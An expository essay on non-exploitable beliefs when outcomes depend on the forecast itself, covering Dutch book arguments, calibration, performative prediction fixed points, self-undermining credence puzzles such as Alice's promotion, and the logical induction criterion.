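# Non-exploitable beliefs about outcomes that depend on the belief itself

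## Betting standards for belief and forecasts that affect their own outcome

A set of probabilities is *non-exploitable* if no bettor of a specified kind can make unlimited profit from it while risking only a limited loss. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use this property as a standard for good belief. The standard goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, who connected the laws of probability with how a bettor could exploit someone who broke them. The bets usually concern something that beliefs cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather or a distant digit of π. But some outcomes depend on the probability that people give them. Depositors who read that their bank will probably fail may withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. Logicians can also write a sentence that refers to its own probability. In these cases the forecaster has no independent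 fact to match, so it is not obvious which belief would be good, or whether any would be.

### Probability as a price

On the betting interpretation, a person who gives an event probability 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. By their own probabilities, a buyer gains 70 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 30 cents with probability 0.7, for an average gain of zero. The price scales with the payout, so in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a ticket that pays S costs qS, where q is the "betting quotient". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the interpretation to mathematics, treating a probability of 50% for a mathematical sentence as an offer to buy or sell, at 50 cents, shares worth 1 dollar if the sentence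 is true.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee the agent a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has degree of belief 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, so they will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. They spend $1.02 and exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 2 cents whatever happens. The Dutch book theorem shows that a bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone whose prices violate the axioms of probability. These axioms require that no probability is negative, that tautologies have probability 1, and that the probability that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. The Dutch book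 argument for obeying the axioms needs this converse, because if people who obeyed them were just as exposed, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to obey.

On a popular view, exposure to a sure loss counts against a person's beliefs because it is a symptom of inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the example, the two tickets together are a dollar under another description, yet the person values them at $1.02. The bookie can exploit this knowing only the victim's prices and nothing more about the world than the victim does, whereas a bettor with inside information can win money from anybody. The loss of money is itself a weak reason to fault the beliefs, because people can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookie who would exploit them, and a bookie who reversed every bet would give them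 a sure gain (the philosopher Alan Hájek's "Czech book").

That reply still assumes that beliefs are tied to how people evaluate bets, and it leaves no room for reasonable uncertainty about logic. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably be less than certain of it. Yet the theorem is a necessary truth, so pricing a bet that pays 1 dollar if it is true at anything below 1 dollar exposes them to a sure loss. One remedy is to require only that a good believer can't be exploited by a restricted set of bettors.

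Restricting them leads to a second form of the standard, which concerns what a bettor can accumulate over unlimited time. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, set it up as a game. Skeptic, the bettor, starts with a capital of 1. In each round Forecaster announces a probability p, Skeptic chooses a number s of tickets to buy at that price (a negative number means selling), and Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic's capital then changes by s(y − p). Skeptic must never risk going into debt. Without this rule, Skeptic could come out ahead even against perfectly good forecasts by doubling the stake after every loss. With it, if the outcomes arise with the stated probabilities, the chance that Skeptic ever multiplies the capital by C is at most 1/C. A hundredfold gain is therefore strong evidence against the forecasts. The standard is more demanding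 if Skeptic may use a wider range of strategies. The "logical induction criterion" of Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, covers only strategies that a computer can generate efficiently.

*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and frequencies, so that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. If they happen 80% of the time instead, a bettor who pays 30 cents for each ticket that returns $1 when the event happens makes an average profit of 50 cents per ticket. Vovk and colleagues turn this into a strategy that never incurs debt, in which the bettor buys tickets in proportion to current capital whenever the forecast is close to 0.3 and otherwise does nothing. If the bettor buys 0.1 tickets for each dollar of capital, every success multiplies the capital by 1.07 and every failure by 0.97. Ten rounds with eight successes raise it by about 62%, and a hundred rounds at that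 rate multiply it by about 120. For events that happen less often than forecast, the bettor sells tickets instead, so every systematic miscalibration corresponds to a winning strategy. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a matching result for decisions: a forecasting procedure is calibrated exactly when its users have no regret, whatever bounded utility function they have. No regret means that someone who always takes the best action for the announced probability would have gained nothing by systematically reading the forecasts differently, such as by treating every 70% as 20%.

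### What the bets take for granted

Betting standards for belief normally assume that betting on a fact does not change it. The converse Dutch book theorem shows that if an agent's prices obey the probability axioms, then for any finite set of bets there is at least one possible state of the world in which the agent does not lose. This protects the agent if the state of the world does not depend on the prices. But when the prices themselves bring about a state in which the agent loses, the harmless state never occurs, even though it is logically possible.

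Correcting one's calibration also relies on outcomes not reacting to the forecast. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes weather forecasters who learned to sort similar weather situations into categories of likelihood and then choose one calibrated number for each category. If it rains on 80% of the days in a category that used to get a forecast of 30%, the forecaster can fix the error by changing the number to 80%, because rain does not react to forecasts. People might react to a forecast about their own behavior. If their reaction to the new number brings the frequency back down to 30%, the correction has only replaced one error with another.

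### Response functions and fixed points

When a forecast affects its own outcome, the *response function* f gives the probability f(p) of the event after the forecaster announces p. A *fixed point* is a forecast p with f(p) = p, which is accurate after its own effect is counted. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They argue that a reader can draw no useful conclusion from a reported probability if the actual one may be far from it.

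Suppose a forecast of p gives an event the probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. A forecast of 0.2 gives it probability 0.38, so anyone who buys a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at 20 cents, makes 18 cents on average. A forecast of 0.9 gives it probability 0.66, so anyone who sells the contract at 90 cents makes 24 cents on average. Only a forecast of 0.5 leaves no expected profit for buyers or sellers, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and keeps announcing the probability produced by the last forecast will move to 0.38, then 0.452, then about 0.481, closing 60% of the remaining gap to 0.5 each time.

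The outcome in this example is *self-fulfilling*, meaning that it becomes more likely as its forecast probability rises. A *self-defeating* outcome becomes less likely as its forecast probability rises, as when a warning of heavy traffic persuades drivers to stay at home. Social scientists worried early on that published election forecasts could have either effect. Whether an accurate forecast exists also depends on the shape of the response function, and three shapes matter here.

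| Shape | Example | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the line f(p) = p once | f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p | 0.5 |
| Crosses it several times | f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Jumps over it | f(p) = 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none |

The curve with three crossings comes from Oesterheld and colleagues, who use it to show how a newspaper's forecast affects the probability of a bank run. Announcing 10% makes the probability 10%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the bank's customers would prefer the first.

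The function with a jump describes an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below one half. Vovk and colleagues attribute the construction to the statistician Philip Dawid, who used it to show that no forecasting strategy is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. If the price is below 50 cents, the event happens and the buyer makes more than 50 cents; if the price is 50 cents or more, the event does not happen and the seller makes at least 50 cents. A bettor who sees the price before choosing a side can therefore make the forecaster lose with a single bet, whatever the price.

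The jump function is not continuous, while the other two are. A function is continuous if small enough changes in the forecast produce changes in the probability that are as small as one likes; loosely, one can draw its graph without lifting the pen. By *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, every continuous function from the range of possible forecasts to itself has at least one fixed point. For a single event, the actual probability cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so a continuous curve must meet the line f(p) = p at some forecast from 0 to 1. A curve with a gap can pass from one side of the line to the other without touching it. The theorem also covers forecasts over several outcomes, where the forecaster announces a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

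Continuity is a weaker requirement than it may sound, because the curve can be as steep as one likes. If a ramp replaces Dawid's jump, so that the probability falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then 0.5 is a fixed point. A small change in the forecast still causes a much larger change in the event's probability, which falls to 0.45 at a forecast of 0.501. A crowd whose members react at slightly different thresholds might produce such a ramp, while a single person or program following a strict rule would produce the jump.

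Brouwer's theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are or which one to choose. Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one if the response always changes by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the forecast, as it does for 0.3 + 0.4p. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ramp is far from meeting it but still has only one fixed point, because a curve that never rises can meet a rising line only once.

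A continuity assumption about the bettors can replace one about the world. Vovk and colleagues prove that if Skeptic's stake must vary continuously with the forecast, Forecaster can always choose a forecast at which Skeptic's capital does not grow, even if Reality picks the outcome after seeing the forecast. This result covers Dawid's event, because a continuous bettor cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at one half.

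### Squared error

Besides using bets, researchers judge forecasts by their inaccuracy, usually measured as *squared error*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. When the event has a fixed probability q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q, so a forecaster who wants a low error should announce the true probability. When q depends on p, both terms change with the forecast, and a forecaster may be able to reduce the expected error by making the outcome easier to predict.

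The Brier score is the average squared error over many forecasts. *Calibeating* (2022) splits it into a calibration score and a "refinement" score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 1/4. Another who announces 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.

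Squared error supports an argument for the probability axioms that involves no bets, but this argument also assumes that your beliefs do not affect the facts. Suppose you believe X to degree 0.8 and not-X to degree 0.1, which breaks the axioms because the two do not add up to 1. Your total squared error is 0.05 if X is true and 1.45 if it is false. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.15 have lower error in both cases, 0.045 and 1.445, and some such improvement exists whenever beliefs break the axioms. Preferring the option that does better in every case is sound only when your choice does not influence which case occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind reader who controls whether X is true. If you hold exactly 0.8 and 0.1, the mind reader makes X true. If you hold anything else, the mind reader makes X false when your belief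 in it is above one half and true otherwise. Switching to 0.85 and 0.15 now raises your error from 0.05 to 1.445, and no pair that obeys the axioms has an error below 0.5.

Three questions therefore arise whenever an outcome depends on the belief about it. Can any belief meet the standard, given how the outcome responds and what the bettors may do? If so, which beliefs meet it, and is there more than one, as with 10% and 90% for the bank? Are those beliefs sensible? Passing a test does little to guarantee that they are. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives the example of a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. A forecaster can pass it on any sequence by forecasting 0 in the first round and then, in every later round, predicting with certainty that the last outcome will repeat.

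## One-shot Dutch books and a promotion that depends on self-doubt

Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is too poor an actor to fake this. To be exact, she will get the promotion if and only if she does not have a *credence*, or degree of belief, of at least 1/2 that she will get it. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapted this case from one by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The case has the same form as Dawid's jump function, with a private belief in place of a public forecast.

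In Greaves's original case, the boss responds gradually to Alice's credence that she will be promoted. If her credence is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 equals the chance it produces, so the response function has one fixed point, and *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) treats the case as unproblematic for that reason. Replacing the gradual response with a threshold removes the fixed point.

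Sentences about their own probability can have the same structure as the promotion case. A *paradoxical sentence* is true exactly when its own probability is below a stated threshold. Campbell-Moore's example is π, the sentence "The probability of π is not greater than or equal to 1/2". It resembles the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"), but π can have a truth value without contradiction. It is true if the agent's credence in it is below 1/2 and false otherwise, so the only puzzle is which credence to have. Campbell-Moore argues against banning such sentences from formal languages, because a language with the ban could not properly express quantification or describe situations like Alice's.

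### A losing bet at every credence

Suppose Alice will buy or sell a $1 ticket on her promotion at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is 0.5, she will not get the promotion, so a bookie sells her a ticket for 50 cents and she loses the 50 cents. If her credence is 0.4, she will get the promotion, so the bookie buys a ticket from her for 40 cents and she loses 60 cents when she pays out the dollar. At 0.9 she loses 90 cents, and at 0 she loses $1. Her loss is smallest, at 50 cents, when her credence is 1/2.

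The bookie wins by knowing the boss's rule and Alice's credence. Alice knows both too, so her loss can't be explained by the bookie having inside information. Obeying the probability axioms doesn't protect her, because the boss's rule excludes the world in which she has a credence of 0.5 and her 50-cent ticket pays out.

Campbell-Moore proves a general version of this result. She calls a sentence "undermining" if fully believing it would make it false and fully disbelieving it would make it true. Suppose the truth of every sentence in a collection depends only on the agent's credences in those sentences, and an undermining sentence settles the truth of all the others. Then whatever credences the agent has, she will lose money by buying or selling some single ticket. Each ticket is worth either 0 or 1 dollar, and an agent willing to buy or sell it at the same price avoids a loss only if that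 price equals the ticket's value. To be safe on every ticket, her credences would have to match the truth exactly, and an undermining sentence makes that impossible. Limiting the bookie to a single bet therefore doesn't protect her, though it would have protected the person who paid 51 cents for each of two opposite tickets.

The theorem of Vovk and colleagues implies that Alice would have at least one safe credence if the bookie's stake had to vary continuously with her credence. Limits of this sort on bettors also let repeated market prices settle near a threshold.

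### Counting only the worlds a credence would produce

The usual betting and accuracy tests of belief compare credences across a fixed list of possible worlds. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that this is the wrong comparison when credences affect the facts. On his view, an agent in Alice's position should evaluate each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if she held it. She can then judge adopting a credence by its result, like any other decision.

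Caie's rule, applied to squared error, requires Alice to violate the probability axioms. The table gives her total error on the statements that she will get the promotion and that she will not.

| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Outcome | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | promotion | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no promotion | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no promotion | 0.72 |
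| 0.5 | 1 | no promotion | 0.25 |

Among pairs of credences that add up to 1, as the axioms require, (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest error. But a credence of 0.5 in promotion already guarantees that she won't get it, so she can raise her credence in not being promoted to 1, which halves the error to 0.25. She can't reduce it further, because a higher credence in promotion would be further from the truth, and a lower one would get her promoted and so be off by more than 0.5.

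Caie also had an argument that doesn't rely on measuring accuracy. Bowen sets it out for a sentence like π, and it carries over to Alice if she has good access to her own mind. Suppose her credence in promotion is at least 1/2. She can tell, so she is more than 50% confident that it is at least 1/2. Given the boss's rule, she is then also more than 50% confident that she won't get the promotion, so her two credences add up to more than 1. Now suppose her credence is below 1/2. She can tell this too, so she is more than 50% confident that she will get the promotion, which contradicts the supposition. So if Alice has good access to her own mind, her credences must break the probability axioms. Caie concluded that rational people sometimes do break them, because it would be strange if rationality required someone to be ignorant of her own beliefs. Bowen finds Caie's conclusion just as hard to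 accept, since it requires a rational person to be more than 50% confident of a statement and at least 50% confident of its negation.

Another of Greaves's cases makes the same rule look worse. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain the child is there (x = 1), each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child (x = 0), all ten are certain to come out. She can be certain of this too, so her total error is just 1, from denying the child in front of her. *Accuracy and the Imps* describes the offer, as Greaves does, as a bribe. Anyone who judges credences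 by the accuracy they bring about should accept it, yet Emily would be rejecting something obvious to make other facts easier to predict.

A third case shows that accuracy can also favor a belief for reasons unrelated to evidence. James must jump a chasm in the Alps, and his chance of making it equals his credence, x, that he will. Every credence is a fixed point, so any credence he adopts will match his chance. But his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Caie's rule would therefore require him to be certain, but would rank certain success and certain failure equally.

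### What the rule requires in other cases

Campbell-Moore tested Caie's rule on variants of the paradoxical sentence and found that it makes stranger demands than credences that add up to 1.5. The statements "Alice will get the promotion" and "Alice will get the promotion or 1 = 2" are obviously logically equivalent. Yet if Alice wants to be accurate about just these two statements, the rule requires her to have credence 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second. The first credence has to stay at 1/2 because the boss reacts to it, while the second can match the truth. This is a more basic failure than breaking the addition axiom, because her credence in a fact depends on how it is worded.

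The rule also conflicts with self-knowledge, even though Caie gave up the axioms partly to accommodate it. Suppose the boss instead promotes Alice if and only if her credence is at most 1/2. Her most accurate credence is again 1/2, and she now gets the promotion. But "my credence is at most 1/2" is now equivalent to "I will get the promotion". If she gives both the same credence, she is only 50% confident that her credence is at most 1/2, when she should be certain of it.

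Other sentences call for negative credences. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes it false and has a squared error of 1/16, whereas the best credence between 0 and 1 is 1/2, with an error of 1/4. In ordinary cases, accuracy gives a reason to require credences between 0 and 1, since any credence below 0 is further from the truth than 0 is, whether the sentence is true or false. Someone who follows Caie's rule can still impose this requirement, but needs a different reason for it.

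These examples are instances of a general construction. Suppose we want the rule to require credence 0.9 in a sentence and 0.3 in its negation. If the sentence is true, this pair has a total squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. We make the sentence false if the agent holds any other pair whose error would be 0.1 or less if the sentence were true, and true otherwise. An agent who moves closer to full belief then makes the sentence false and has a much larger error, so (0.9, 0.3) is the best pair available. In a language that can express enough such conditions, the method works for any pair whose total error, measured against either truth value, is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore concludes that no relaxed version of the probability axioms could describe what the rule permits in general.

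The requirements also change with the measure of error. For example, a sentence might be true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The candidates for the smallest error are then (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), where the first number is her credence in the sentence and the second is her credence in its negation. The sentence is true under both. The second pair has the smaller squared error, 0.20 against 0.25, but the first has the smaller absolute error, which adds the distances without squaring them, at 0.5 against 0.6. In ordinary cases the choice of measure matters much less, because a wide class of measures supports the same conclusion, that credences should obey the axioms.

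### Losing as little as possible

One could also try to repair the betting test directly. Caie suggested that an agent who cannot avoid a losing set of bets should, if possible, have the credences that minimize her possible loss. This rule at least distinguishes a credence of 0, which can cost Alice a dollar on a single ticket, from a credence of 0.6, which can cost her 60 cents.

Campbell-Moore tried to make the suggestion precise and found that it depends on which bets one counts. Alice cannot minimize her loss on every combination of bets at once. On the two single tickets she does best with credences (0.5, 1), which cost her 50 cents on the promotion ticket and nothing on the second. But at those prices she would pay $1.50 for both tickets, and exactly one of them pays a dollar, so she would lose 50 cents on the pair. Credences of (0.5, 0.5) remove that loss but add a loss of 50 cents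 on the second ticket.

Counting only single tickets gives Alice an answer, but it doesn't give one for some other sentences. If we change 0.6 to 0.55 in the two-part sentence above, credences of (0.5, 0) risk 50 cents on one ticket and nothing on the other, while (0.55, 0.2) risks 45 cents and 20 cents. Neither pair is better on both tickets. The first has the lower average loss (25 cents against 32.5) and the second has the lower worst loss (45 cents against 50), so we have to choose which of the two to minimize.

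In Alice's case, the worst-loss rule allows her to obey the axioms. Her worst loss is 50 cents as long as her credence in promotion is 1/2 and her credence in no promotion is anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Campbell-Moore prefers the average loss, arguing that an agent who wants to limit her losses has no reason to risk an avoidable extra 50 cents on the second ticket. But the average loss on single tickets is the average absolute error. So the betting rule is Caie's accuracy rule with a different measure of error, and it has the same drawbacks, including different credences in equivalent statements. It can also require different credences than the squared-error rule does, in which case nobody can follow both.

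### Betting at other prices

Campbell-Moore responds that Alice should not bet at her credences. If her credence is 0.4, she knows this and can work out from the boss's rule that she will get the promotion. She should then be willing to pay anything up to a dollar for the ticket. If her credence is 0.5, the ticket is worthless and she should pay nothing. The bookie can't profit from these prices because the outcome depends on what she believes, not on the prices she accepts.

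Someone who defines a credence as a willingness to bet at certain prices can't give this response. For everyone else, it has some independent support, since philosophers already recognize cases in which credences and sensible betting prices differ, such as when the bookie knows more than the bettor. For a bet that pays if either a coin lands heads or Alice gets the promotion, Campbell-Moore tentatively suggests a price equal to Alice's credence in heads if her credence in promotion is at least 1/2, and a dollar otherwise, but doesn't give a general rule.

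A small change to the case defeats the response. Campbell-Moore mentions a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's fair betting price for it is below 1/2. Similarly, Alice's boss could watch the prices at which she trades and ignore her private beliefs. She would then lose money at any single price at which she will both buy and sell, and she would have no second set of numbers to use instead. Even in the original case, separating prices from credences protects her money but doesn't settle what she should believe. If she adopted her betting price as her new credence, she would move from 0.4 to 1, no longer get the promotion, and have to move again to 0. Campbell-Moore suggests that Alice should perhaps bet at odds that differ from her credences.

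### Accuracy from the agent's present position

Emily's case suggests that Caie's rule wrongly gives a credence credit for changing the world to fit it. The philosophers Konek and Levinstein, whom Campbell-Moore follows here, distinguish the act of coming to have a credence from the state of having it. The act can change the world, and one can judge it by its effects, like any other act. The state is good to the extent that it fits the world, whether or not it helped bring about that fit. Alice should therefore ask how accurate various credences would be if the facts stayed as her present credence makes them.

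Campbell-Moore considers two ways of doing this, which lead to very different recommendations. Suppose Alice now has credence 1/3 in promotion and 2/3 in no promotion. She could use these as weights to calculate the expected squared error of every alternative. She would find that her present credences have the lowest expected error, as would anyone whose credences obey the axioms. This preserves the usual argument for the axioms but ignores what Alice knows about herself. Campbell-Moore illustrates the problem with Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie is badly wrong about her own credence, yet by this calculation she has no reason to change her beliefs.

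The other method, which Campbell-Moore favors, lets Alice use her knowledge of her own credence. At 1/3 she knows that she will get the promotion, so credences of (1, 0) look perfect. Once she holds them, she knows that she won't get it, so (0, 1) looks perfect. Once she holds those, (1, 0) looks perfect again, so the method replaces a bad recommendation with an endless series of revisions. The same method gives Emily the sensible answer, because the child is in front of her whatever she believes, so denying it looks inaccurate to her.

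Campbell-Moore shows that the cycle stops if a *set* of credence functions represents a person's state of belief. A set is stable if each member recommends a member of the set and is recommended by one. For Alice, the set containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) is stable because each recommends the other. Campbell-Moore says that the details and interpretation of this approach still need work, and it isn't obvious what it would be like for Alice to be in such a state.

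### Suspending judgment

Bowen recommends a more familiar attitude, suspending judgment about the paradoxical sentence. A credence of 0.5 doesn't capture this attitude, because someone who knows that a coin is fair has credence 0.5 in heads without suspending judgment about anything relevant. It also gives the wrong results when claims are combined. If a person suspends judgment on three independent claims and we represent this by 0.5 for each, her credence has to be 0.125 that all three are true and 0.875 that at least one is, though she would naturally suspend judgment on these two combined claims as well.

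Bowen instead represents suspended judgment by an *imprecise credence*, a set of probability functions whose values for the sentence extend on both sides of 0.5, such as 0.3 to 0.7. Each function in the set obeys the probability axioms, so this proposal departs from the axioms much less than Caie's (0.5, 1) does. The range need not run from 0 to 1, and Bowen thinks a person with that full range could never learn anything, because updating each function on new evidence leaves the ends of the range at 0 and 1.

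Whether suspending judgment helps Alice depends on how the boss's rule is worded. In Campbell-Moore's version, she gets the promotion unless she has a credence of at least 1/2. If she suspends judgment, she arguably has no such credence, so she gets the promotion, and once she realizes this she should become certain that she will get it. In Bowen's version, she gets the promotion if her credence is below 0.5 and doesn't if it is 0.5 or more. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 satisfies neither condition, so the rule leaves the outcome open and suspending judgment looks reasonable. The response therefore seems to succeed partly because the case is incompletely described.

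Suspending judgment also reduces Alice's betting losses but doesn't always eliminate them. On a common rule for imprecise credences, she would buy a ticket only at 30 cents or less and sell one only at 70 cents or more. If the bookie knows that suspending judgment will get her the promotion, he can buy a ticket from her at 70 cents and make 30 cents. If he knows that it won't, he can sell her one at 30 cents and make the same amount. Her 30-cent loss is still smaller than the 50 cents she must lose with any precise credence. The full range from 0 to 1 would protect her completely, but Bowen considers that range too rigid to serve as the general form of suspended judgment.

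The boss can close the gap in his rule by promoting Alice exactly if her credence is below 0.5 or she suspends judgment. Suspending judgment then guarantees the promotion and is as unstable as any precise credence. Philosophers call this a "revenge" problem, a new paradox built from the solution to an old one. Bowen answers that in such a case it should be indeterminate which imprecise attitude the agent has. A further sentence can refer to that indeterminacy, and Bowen repeats the answer one level up.

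Another view is that the norms of rationality are indeterminate, rather than the agent's mind. Alice may have a definite credence, but there may be no fact about whether rationality permits it. This fits the symmetry of the case, in which every argument for raising her credence turns into an argument for lowering it. However, it doesn't help Alice choose a credence, and the bookie can take her money whether or not her credence was permissible.

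Paradoxes of this kind do not need bets, or an agent who can perfectly tell her credences on one side of 1/2 from those on the other, as Caie's argument did. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, starts from the modest principle that it is irrational to give any credence to a combination of the form "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be the sentence "The rational credence in L is 0". If A is L, both halves of the combination state L, so by the principle the rational credence in L is 0. But this is what L states, so we have proved L, and the rational credence in something we have proved is not 0. One response Schechter lists is that L has no rational credence at all, which means admitting that some apparently meaningful sentences have none.

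### When no credence is safe

Standards other than betting fail in the same way. Bas van Fraassen proposed that a credence is irrational if it cannot be calibrated, that is, matched to the frequency of true claims, even after adding any number of similar claims. A credence of 1/4 that a particular card is a diamond passes, because it matches the frequency of diamonds in the whole pack. Mahtani's *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* discusses an example in which Annie considers a sentence that is true exactly if her credence in it is below 0.5. Similar sentences have to follow the same rule, so if her credence is below 0.5 they are all true, and otherwise they are all false. The gap between her credence and the frequency is therefore at least 0.5, however many sentences she adds.

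Mahtani proposes judging an agent's credences by whether *someone* could hold them and be calibrated. A colleague who knows that Alice's credence is 0.4 can be certain that Alice will get the promotion, and be right. The colleague could also adopt any credence Alice might hold without affecting the outcome. On this view, Alice merely has a blind spot about herself, and the usual case for the probability axioms survives. Caie replies that it is hard to see why this kind of calibration should matter unless it is a goal for the agent. If it is a goal, it seems odd to credit Alice with a success that only other people could have.

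Caie's objection to van Fraassen's standard also applies to the Dutch book test. If every credence that Annie could have in the sentence is irrational, she cannot avoid being irrational, which conflicts with the plausible principle that people ought to do something only if they can. Even if we reject that principle and accept that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes, the test gives the same verdict on a credence of 1/2, which costs her 50 cents, and a credence of 0, which costs her a dollar. The person who paid $1.02 for two tickets worth a dollar had faulty credences because they could have avoided the loss by changing them. Alice loses at every precise credence she could hold, so a bookie's ability to exploit her credence is not enough to make it irrational.

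## Logical induction and the sentence that says its own price is low

Alice's bookie could always tell which side of 1/2 her credence was on, however close it came, and he switched his bet at exactly 1/2. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *logical induction criterion*, which excludes such bettors. It allows only bettors whose strategies a computer can produce in a reasonable time and whose bets vary continuously with prices. They wanted a standard that, unlike the classical Dutch book test, permits reasonable uncertainty about mathematics. They also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. For sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 80 cents, the algorithm's prices approach 80 cents.

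### The criterion

The criterion applies to a market in logical sentences that never closes. On each day n, a program gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) from 0 to 1, which is the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. These prices represent a reasoner's beliefs on that day.

A *deductive process* supplies the facts by releasing a finite set of sentences each day and never withdrawing any. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner sets reasonable prices for sentences before the process releases them. Long before anyone can compute the nth digit of π, it gives a probability of about 10% to the statement that the digit is a 7.

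A *trader* is a program that outputs, for each day n, formulas for how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell in this market, given the prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares φ with its double negation, "not not φ". It buys P_n(not not φ) − P_n(φ) shares of φ and sells the same number of "not not φ". If the prices are 40 cents for φ and 50 cents for the double negation, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5 cents. The holdings cancel, so it gains 1 cent without any information about whether φ is true.

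Traders must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time a trader takes to write its formulas for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The formulas may combine prices and rational numbers only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by quantities of at least 1. These formulas are all continuous, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

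A trader may hold shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled and may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the process has released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

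Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day without end. A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that never pay out. Suppose the process releases "φ or ψ" but never settles either one. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

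A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor whose prices a computer can calculate.

### Prices that leave nothing to gain

The prices in the logical induction algorithm depend on what traders will order, and the orders depend on the prices. A paradoxical sentence adds another loop, because its truth also depends on its price. Such sentences exist in ordinary arithmetic. A program computes the prices, and arithmetic can describe what programs do, so Gödel's diagonal lemma provides a sentence that is provably true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8.

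For example, a single trader that knows how this sentence works might order 10(0.8 − x) shares when the price is x. Its demand falls steadily as the price rises and passes through zero at 0.8.

| Price | Order | Sentence | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | buys 1 share | true | 30 cents |
| 0.79 | buys 0.1 shares | true | 2.1 cents |
| 0.80 | none | false | 0 |
| 0.81 | sells 0.1 shares | false | 8.1 cents |
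| 0.90 | sells 1 share | false | 90 cents |

Only a price of 0.8 leaves the trader without a profit. To find such prices in general, Garrabrant and colleagues use a *price-adjustment map*, which adds the number of shares ordered to the current price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Here it turns x into 8 − 9x, subject to the cut-offs, and its only fixed point is 0.8. Adding shares to prices has no economic meaning, but it ensures that the trader can't profit at a fixed point. If the trader is buying there, the price must already be $1, because otherwise the map would raise it, and nobody can profit from buying at $1. Similarly, if the trader is selling, the price must already be zero, and nobody can profit from selling at that price.

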